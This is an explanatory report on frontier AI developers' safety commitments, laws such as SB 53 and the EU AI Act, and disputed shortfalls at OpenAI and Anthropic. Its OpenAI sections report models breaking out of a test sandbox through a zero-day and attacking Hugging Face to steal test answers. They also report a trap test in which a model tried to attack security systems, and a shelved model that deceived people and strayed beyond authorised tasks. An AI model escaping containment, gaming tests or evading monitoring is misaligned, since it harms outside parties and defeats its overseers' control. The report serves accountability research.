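# Comparing how well frontier AI developers keep their safety commitments

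## What have AI developers promised, and what counts as breaking a promise?

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Since 2023, most of them have made public promises about safety. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network), publish the results, protect the models from theft, and hold back a model if they cannot make it safe enough. They made some of these promises to governments, and others in their own policies or in interviews with their chief executives. In this report, "commitment" covers all of these promises.

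Hardly any of these commitments had legal force when the companies made them. Until 2026, a developer that broke one risked little more than bad publicity, and no public body recorded what each developer had done.

### The promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Under the text of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would:

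1. have people inside and outside the company attack each major new model to find its dangers, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. guard the weights of unreleased models, the numerical parameters that anyone needs in order to run a copy;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish a report on every significant new model;
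7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias;
8. build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Outsiders can check some of these commitments far better than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but outsiders mostly can't see how well it guards its weights, and whether it gave research on bias enough priority is a matter of opinion. A commitment is checkable if it is specific enough that an outsider could tell from public evidence whether the company kept it, and the sixth is probably the most checkable of the eight.

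Even the sixth commitment sets no deadline, so a company that publishes its report two months after the release can argue that it has kept its word. The scope is also unclear. The commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, these commitments cover practically every flagship model released since. But if it means the day of release, a company can leave out any new model that trails a competitor's.

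Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Elon Musk's xAI was in neither group.

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The signatories included all seven companies from the July 2023 group, Cohere and IBM from the September group, and seven newcomers: xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does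 when it finds them. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai also signed days before the February summit, as MLex (2025) reported.

The signatories also agreed on what a framework should contain. According to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how it chose them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. This kind of promise is a pause pledge, and it is the most demanding commitment in the document.

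The signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided that the companies explain the changes publicly. The companies may also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company judges that balance itself. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the agreement but said, in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, that regulation would have to accompany it.

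In the Seoul text, the signatories affirmed nearly the whole White House list as current best practice, including public reporting on what their models can and cannot do. So xAI and Mistral, which had not signed the White House commitments, took on a version of the same promise.

### The companies' own policies and their leaders' pledges

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve as of December 2025, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. The pause pledges vary more than the Seoul text suggests. METR found conditions for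 halting a release in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI have only the release conditions, Magic and Nvidia have only the development conditions, and Cohere has neither.

In a hypothetical example, Halden AI is about to release a model called H4. The only danger its framework names is that the model could help a person with an ordinary science degree make a known biological weapon.

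- **The test.** Halden recruits 60 science graduates and asks them to plan a set of laboratory tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. Half of them may use H4 and half only a search engine. Experts mark the plans out of 100.
- **The capability threshold.** The framework sets it at an average gain of 20 points. The H4 group scores 58 and the other group 31, a gain of 27, so H4 has crossed the threshold.
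- **The required safeguard.** Halden must now add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the filter must survive 200 hours of attack by outside testers. The testers get through at hour 90.
- **The release decision.** Under its own framework Halden cannot release H4 yet. It repairs the filter, the new version lasts the full 200 hours, and the model goes out with a system card, the report on a model's tests and risks that a developer publishes with a release.

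Halden chose the 20-point threshold, designed the test and hired the experts. If it had set the threshold at 30, the same result would have allowed it to release H4 without a filter.

Real frameworks are mostly vaguer than Halden's. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, is met if a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Anthropic's, in version 2.2 of its framework, if a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. People can reasonably disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed such a threshold. METR singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to check, though a poor test can still produce a misleading score.

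One-off pledges by leaders are the loosest kind of commitment. For example, a chief executive might tell a legislature that the company will submit its models to outside testing, or a company might promise in a blog post to set aside a fixed share of its computing power for safety research. Such a pledge may be more specific than anything in a framework, but companies don't publish updated versions of it as they do with frameworks. When a company's conduct later changes, it can be hard to tell whether the company broke the pledge, withdrew it or forgot about it.

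### From promise to law

"Most risk management initiatives remain voluntary", Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report*, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that take in more than $500 million a year. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, such a company must:

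- write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day of release, with summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
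- make no materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The third duty closes the gap in the White House text, since publishing a report two months late is now unlawful in California.

New York's RAISE Act has much the same core. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* raises the fine to $3 million for repeat violations and rules out private lawsuits.

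The European Union's AI Act places duties on everyone who sells general-purpose models in the EU, with heavier duties for the most advanced models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) puts the threshold for these models at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the California figure. The duties began on 2 August 2025. A Code of Practice, published the month before, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance some other way.

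Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than California's $1 million. Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) gave August 2027 as the start of fines for models already on the European market by 2 August 2025.

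In all three places, the company still writes most of the rules it must follow. California requires a framework describing how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but the statute doesn't set the thresholds. New York requires a description "in detail". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories of the European Code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether to proceed, although their risk tiers must be measurable and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's arrangement on the grounds that companies hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims. An awkward consequence is that Halden could break California law by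 ignoring its 200-hour rule, while a competitor whose framework has no such rule could legally release the same model with a worse filter.

The new laws also make it unclear whether the oldest promises still apply. The companies meant the White House commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but did not specify whose regulations. A developer might now argue that California or the EU has released it from the commitments, though it could hardly argue that about anything it did before August 2025.

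### Kinds of shortfall

"Shortfall" here means any gap between a commitment and a company's conduct. Distinguishing between kinds of shortfall matters because critics often call them all broken promises.

| Kind | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Conduct that contradicts a commitment while it is in force | Halden releases H4 with the filter that failed at hour 90 |
| Missed deadline | The company has not done what it promised by the promised date, even if it does it later | Halden promises a framework by February 2025 and publishes it in June |
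| Weakening | A change that removes or loosens a commitment, so that later conduct no longer breaches it | Halden cuts the filter test from 200 hours to 80, then releases H4 |
| Disputed lapse | The company and its critics disagree on what the commitment required or whether the company met it | Halden promises to test "major" releases and skips an update that critics consider major |
| Alleged legal violation | A claim, which no court or regulator has yet upheld, that the company broke a statute | A watchdog tells California's Attorney General that Halden ignored its own framework |

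In the first and third cases, the public ends up with the same model behind the same filter. A tally of breaches would include only one of them, so weakenings need to be counted separately. A weakening can also involve a breach. The Seoul signatories promised to explain their changes publicly, so a signatory that loosens its framework without giving reasons has broken that promise, whatever the new version permits. It may also have broken the law in California.

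A safety incident, in which a model does harm or comes close to it, differs from any of these. A breach means that a company has broken its word, and either can happen without the other. If Halden's filter passes its 200 hours and a user still gets around it a month later, that is an incident, but Halden has kept its commitment. Halden would commit a breach without an incident if it released H4 with the broken filter and nobody ever misused it.

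An incident is evidence of a breach when it shows that the company lacked a safeguard it had promised or never ran a test it had promised to run. The company also breaks a promise if it had committed to reporting such incidents and didn't. The legal duty to report is narrow, and most chatbot scandals in the news fall well short of its threshold. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident involves death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage); or a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

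### What counts as evidence

The best evidence that a company fell short of a commitment is an admission by the company or someone speaking for it. The next best is the company's own documents. Comparing two dated versions of a framework can show that the company weakened it, and a system card dated after the model's release can show that the card was late. A missing report proves that the company did not publish one, but it doesn't show whether the company ran the tests.

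Press reports carry less weight, and how much less depends on their sources. A leaked memo that a newspaper has seen counts for more than the recollection of one anonymous former employee. An event described in a press report is treated as reported, not established, until the company confirms it or documents support it.

Allegations by the campaign groups and researchers who monitor the companies need the most care, because they usually combine a fact with an interpretation. Anyone can check the fact if it comes from a public document, but the claim that the company's conduct broke a commitment remains an allegation unless the commitment's wording allows no other reading. A fair account of an allegation includes the company's reply, and a company that declines to comment has not admitted anything.

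Official records will not replace these sources soon. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the annual summaries it must produce from January 2027 will be anonymized.

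## Where has OpenAI fallen short?

Critics have accused OpenAI of falling short on safety commitments it made to governments, in its own framework and through its leaders. OpenAI usually accepts the facts but disputes that they show a broken commitment. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had ruled on any of the cases below.

| Date | What happened | Kind of shortfall | OpenAI's position |
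|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | A safety team reportedly received far less computing power than OpenAI had pledged | Reported breach | Closed the team and gave no figures |
| May 2024 | News broke that exit agreements barred former staff from criticising the company | None, since no safety commitment covered them | Admitted and withdrawn |
| February 2025 | The system card for Deep Research came 23 days after the release | Disputed lapse | Says it ran the tests before release |
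| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 came out without a system card | Disputed lapse | Says it owed none |
| April 2025 | A new framework clause let OpenAI loosen safeguards if a rival did | Weakening | Announced the change itself |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex came out, allegedly without safeguards against the model's own misconduct | Disputed lapse, alleged legal violation | Denies that the framework required them |
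| July 2026 | Models under test escaped and broke into another company | Safety incident, alleged breach | Admits the escape and the lack of monitoring |
| June–September 2026 | Three models came out without published risk tiers | Disputed lapse, alleged legal violation | "Confident" that it complied |

### Pledges and reports, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" over four years. Unlike most such pledges, this one included a figure, but it had no schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team nothing until 2026 without breaking it.

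OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever and had just resigned, wrote on X that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do", but did not mention the 20%. OpenAI said that other research groups would carry on the work, but outsiders can't tell how much computing power those groups received for it. OpenAI probably broke its commitment, although the evidence on the amounts comes mainly from anonymous sources.

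The same month, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman admitted that the documents contained such a clause, wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", and said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. The company then released former employees from the terms. These agreements weaken the evidence from before mid-2024, because the people who knew most about OpenAI's conduct had a large financial reason to keep quiet. They don't count as a shortfall here, because no public safety commitment ruled them out.

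Two disputes from early 2025 concern the White House commitment to publish a report on every significant new model. On 2 February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card 23 days later, on 25 February. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done its safety testing before the 2 February release. Critics can call the card late, but they can't name a date that OpenAI missed because the commitment has no deadline.

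OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, amid press reports that the company had shortened its safety testing. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card. Whether that excuses OpenAI depends on what the White House text means by "current industry frontier". GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, so OpenAI owed a report if the phrase refers to the frontier in July 2023, but not if it refers to the frontier on release day, when stronger models were already available.

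The day after the GPT-4.1 release, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It had described its plans for this document in a progress report on the White House commitments (OpenAI, 2023) and published the first version in December 2023. Under the 2025 revision, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

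This change weakens OpenAI's commitment, though OpenAI made it openly, in a way the Seoul commitments allow. In practice, the safeguards OpenAI promises now depend partly on how careless its competitors are.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The revised framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and when OpenAI uses it heavily for its own research. A model that reaches Critical needs stronger safeguards, starting during development.

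On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the company's first launch at the High level for cybersecurity, with OpenAI "activating the associated safeguards". The model had passed OpenAI's preset thresholds on three sets of hacking tests: competition puzzles, flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers those tests too easy to prove that a model is dangerous, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could no longer rule the danger out.

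Some of the safeguards that go with a High rating protect against misuse by people, and others protect against misalignment, in which the model works against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The cybersecurity safeguards that OpenAI described at the start of the card were meant to "impede and disrupt threat actors", which covers only misuse. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged within days that OpenAI had released the model without the required protections against misalignment. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

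OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards apply only when a High cybersecurity rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

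There are good reasons to doubt this defence. OpenAI published its reading of the wording in the system card released with the model, so nobody outside the company could have known of it beforehand. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It assumed the model lacked this ability, yet it assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule that out. In the same card, OpenAI credited GPT-5.3-Codex with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons", which sounds a lot like long-range autonomy.

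The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public rankings of how long a task an AI can complete on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher presents the Midas Project's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same view.

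According to Gallagher, OpenAI did acknowledge on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. That makes it harder to accuse the company of misleading the public, which SB 53 also forbids. But a reader who stopped at the introduction would have learned only that the safeguards were active.

The critics' interpretation is probably the better one, but whether OpenAI fell short remains disputed because no independent body decides such questions before a release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

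### The escape of July 2026

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI revealed that two models had broken out of a locked-down test environment. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was more capable and still unreleased. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were taking a cybersecurity test and used a previously unknown software flaw, or zero-day, to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers. They reportedly worked for days without human direction.

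*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments at least three times in three weeks, each time with safeguards that the company had deliberately lowered. Developers lower safeguards in such tests to see the most a model can do.

This incident was also a breach if a promised safeguard was missing. OpenAI has admitted that it was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model.

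OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. In February it had argued that a High rating required protections against misalignment only if the model also had long-range autonomy. Models that spend days attacking another company seem to meet that condition even on OpenAI's reading. "So where are the safeguards now", asked Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project. OpenAI could answer that the framework's rule covers "large-scale internal deployment", not test runs. Still, the charge is stronger than in February, because OpenAI has conceded that one obvious protection was missing.

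Johnston, Calvin and others went further and argued that the models had reached the Critical threshold. At that level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Either of two abilities is enough to make a model Critical for cybersecurity:

- It can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help.
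- It can devise and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Johnston thought a plain reading favoured the critics, but conceded that the phrase about severity leaves room for dispute. The flaws the models used may not have been of the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The second condition has no severity requirement, but people could argue just as long about whether the attack was new enough, or Hugging Face well enough defended, to meet it.

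OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold. It called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Its later statements imply that the models had not met it. In August it gave all its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a High rating, and in September it named a different model as the first to reach Critical. OpenAI still paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident, which is part of what a Critical rating would have required.

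OpenAI's main defence is that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, a conclusion it reached by rerunning the events (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If so, customers were never using the system that attacked Hugging Face. But *Path to Astra* also describes a trap that OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in the original test, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the trials, which makes it hard to regard the behaviour in July as a one-off.

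The escape is weak evidence of whether OpenAI keeps its commitments better or worse than its rivals. The public knows about it because OpenAI disclosed it, and a company that watched its models less closely, or disclosed less about them, might have a cleaner record. The escape did expose a gap in the commitments themselves. Most of them concern what a company does before it releases a model. The damage to Hugging Face happened during testing, and one of the two models had not been released.

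It is also unclear whether the incident triggered SB 53's reporting duty, because the law's exception for deception during a test may not cover models being tested for hacking skill. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI itself wanted the state to strengthen the law.

### The August slowdown

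On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that, after several days of tests, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and testing.

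This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. The framework required a response, and the company gave one before it was certain that the model had crossed the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official saying that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. OpenAI may also have been the first leading developer to slow a model's release because of its abilities.

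The "halt" was only partial, though, as OpenAI continued some activities under tighter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra within days. The release came only about a month after the first warning.

That may be all the framework demands, since development can resume as soon as OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, with no minimum wait. OpenAI also produced evidence that the safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it never took the bait in the test modelled on the July attack. But OpenAI designed those tests and judged the results, much as Halden did in the earlier example.

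On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Most of the text dated from 2023, and the company said it no longer fitted the systems it was building. One new rule, already in force, requires a monitor during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Constantin reported. The monitor samples every token, the small chunk of text a model reads or writes, and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) added that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

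So far, OpenAI's rewrite of its rules looks like a tightening, though it came after the failure it was meant to prevent. Rewriting the rules just as a model reached the highest threshold gave OpenAI an obvious opportunity to loosen them, but the changes it announced in August made them stricter, and on 1 September it was still applying the old definition of Critical.

### The missing risk tiers

By then OpenAI had a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and faced a second dispute under California's SB 53 because of it. Announcing the document on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that it explained how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is OpenAI's framework under SB 53.

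That choice matters because the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold is in the Preparedness Framework. In the newer document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't expressly promise to halt development. OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, so a lawyer could argue that both are binding. If only the newer one is binding, OpenAI could break its best-known promise, to halt development, without violating California law.

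The newer framework covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI defines risk tiers from 1 to 3 for all of them except manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory".

On 14 September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. The company had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a risk tier in their system cards. OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through its system cards and frameworks.

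Anyone can check the system cards and see that the tiers are missing. It is less clear whether OpenAI had promised to publish them, because its wording is weaker than the accusation implies. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it promised to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches", but it never expressly promised to publish the tiers themselves.

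The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because Tier 3 has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 2 closely resembles High. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it effectively told the public that the model was in Tier 3. The biological tiers correspond to the framework's thresholds in a similar way.

Loss of control is the serious gap, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. Under the newer framework, a model is in Tier 2 if it can reliably evade detection across a range of tests, and in Tier 3 if monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. If OpenAI had published a tier, the public would have learned whether it believed it could still catch its own models misbehaving, just after two of them had broken out of a test. OpenAI could reply that most of these tiers are marked as provisional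 in the framework, and that its alignment tests measure much the same things under another name. On the wording alone, the case that OpenAI failed to publish a proper assessment of loss of control is stronger than the case that it failed to publish a number.

If a court treated each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. That is about 0.0004% of OpenAI's value, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion.

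OpenAI wrote in the same framework in May that its "environments are continuously monitored". Two months later, it was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. The quoted sentence comes from a passage on protecting models and data from theft, so OpenAI could say that it meant a different kind of monitoring.

### A shelved model and a lawsuit

Late in September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Hale, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model,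 GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI had delayed the Astra release and then gone ahead with it. This time it abandoned a release, at some commercial cost. Jain referred to company standards but did not cite a published threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether any commitment required the decision. The decision is good evidence that safety tests can lead OpenAI to stop a product, but weaker evidence that its public promises can.

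Meanwhile, regulators were becoming more active. At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office said it was formally investigating the Hugging Face incident (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, would probably step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

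California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that threatens the health or safety of a whole community.

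No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI has admitted that it was not monitoring the model that escaped, so the dispute is likely to depend on what the company knew beforehand and what it had told the public. OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its products would have stopped the attack, but this does not fully answer the state's objection to how it developed and tested its models before release.

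## Where has Anthropic fallen short, and which lapses are disputed?

Anthropic has admitted only small breaches. Its larger shortfalls were promises it weakened before they could restrict what it did. The most important case came in February 2026, when it removed its pause pledge.

| Date | What happened | Kind of shortfall | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus came out, allegedly against a promise not to push the frontier forward | Disputed lapse | Many employees deny a breach |
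| July 2024 | A co-founder acknowledged that some severance agreements had barred criticism | None, since no safety commitment covered them | Admitted and withdrawn |
| October 2024 | Anthropic listed four departures from its own testing rules | Missed deadline, minor breaches | Reported them itself and called the risk minimal |
| March 2025 | It dropped a promise to define the next safety level in advance | Weakening | Calls the old promise "outdated" |
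| May 2025 | It narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop | Weakening | Calls it a "minor revision" |
| February 2026 | It removed the pause pledge | Weakening | Defends the change |
| April 2026 | It allegedly published a risk discussion of Claude Mythos Preview weeks late | Disputed lapse | Its system card implies that it was on time |
| July–September 2026 | It disclosed that Claude models had got into outside systems during tests | Safety incident | Admits it and blames a misconfiguration |
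| August 2026 | Its public risk report allegedly understated how fast AI was speeding up research | Disputed lapse | Said in November that it had met the threshold, based on forecasts |

### The if-then rules of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model could do certain dangerous things, and it arranged these requirements in ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was meant partly for models that could substantially help someone obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it called for better protection against both misuse and theft.

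The pause pledge followed from the ladder, because a model might be ready before its safeguards were. In that case, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic more plainly called the 2023 text "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

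Some critics believe Anthropic also made a broader promise not to advance the state of the art at all. They accused it of breaking this promise in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and presented the model as stronger than its rivals. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled raising this with many Anthropic employees, many of whom denied that the company had broken any such promise. Another commenter wrote that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had told early investors that Anthropic would not advance the frontier.

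Neither commenter supplied the wording of the promise, and the allegation can't be settled without it. If Amodei made the promise only to investors, in private, it was not a public commitment, though the investors might feel misled. The employees' answer turned out to matter more than the allegation, because they reportedly contrasted these vague assurances with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

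### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

When Anthropic published the second version of its policy in October 2024, it also listed four ways in which it had not followed the first version to the letter. Anthropic (2026) still shows the list on its policy page:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others it considered better, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text as well.
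- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one field, the tests were not designed to provide the promised safety margin, which was meant to give warning while models were still a factor of six in scale short of danger.

Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. Outsiders could hardly have discovered any of them, so the list is evidence of the company's honesty as well as its non-compliance.

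The new version also relaxed two of these rules. The interval between tests went from three months to six, and a rough estimate replaced the sixfold margin. Anthropic lengthened the interval because rushing had made the tests worse, and dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet predict a model's abilities precisely enough to guarantee one. But when a company misses a target and then relaxes it, outsiders can't easily tell whether its reasons are good.

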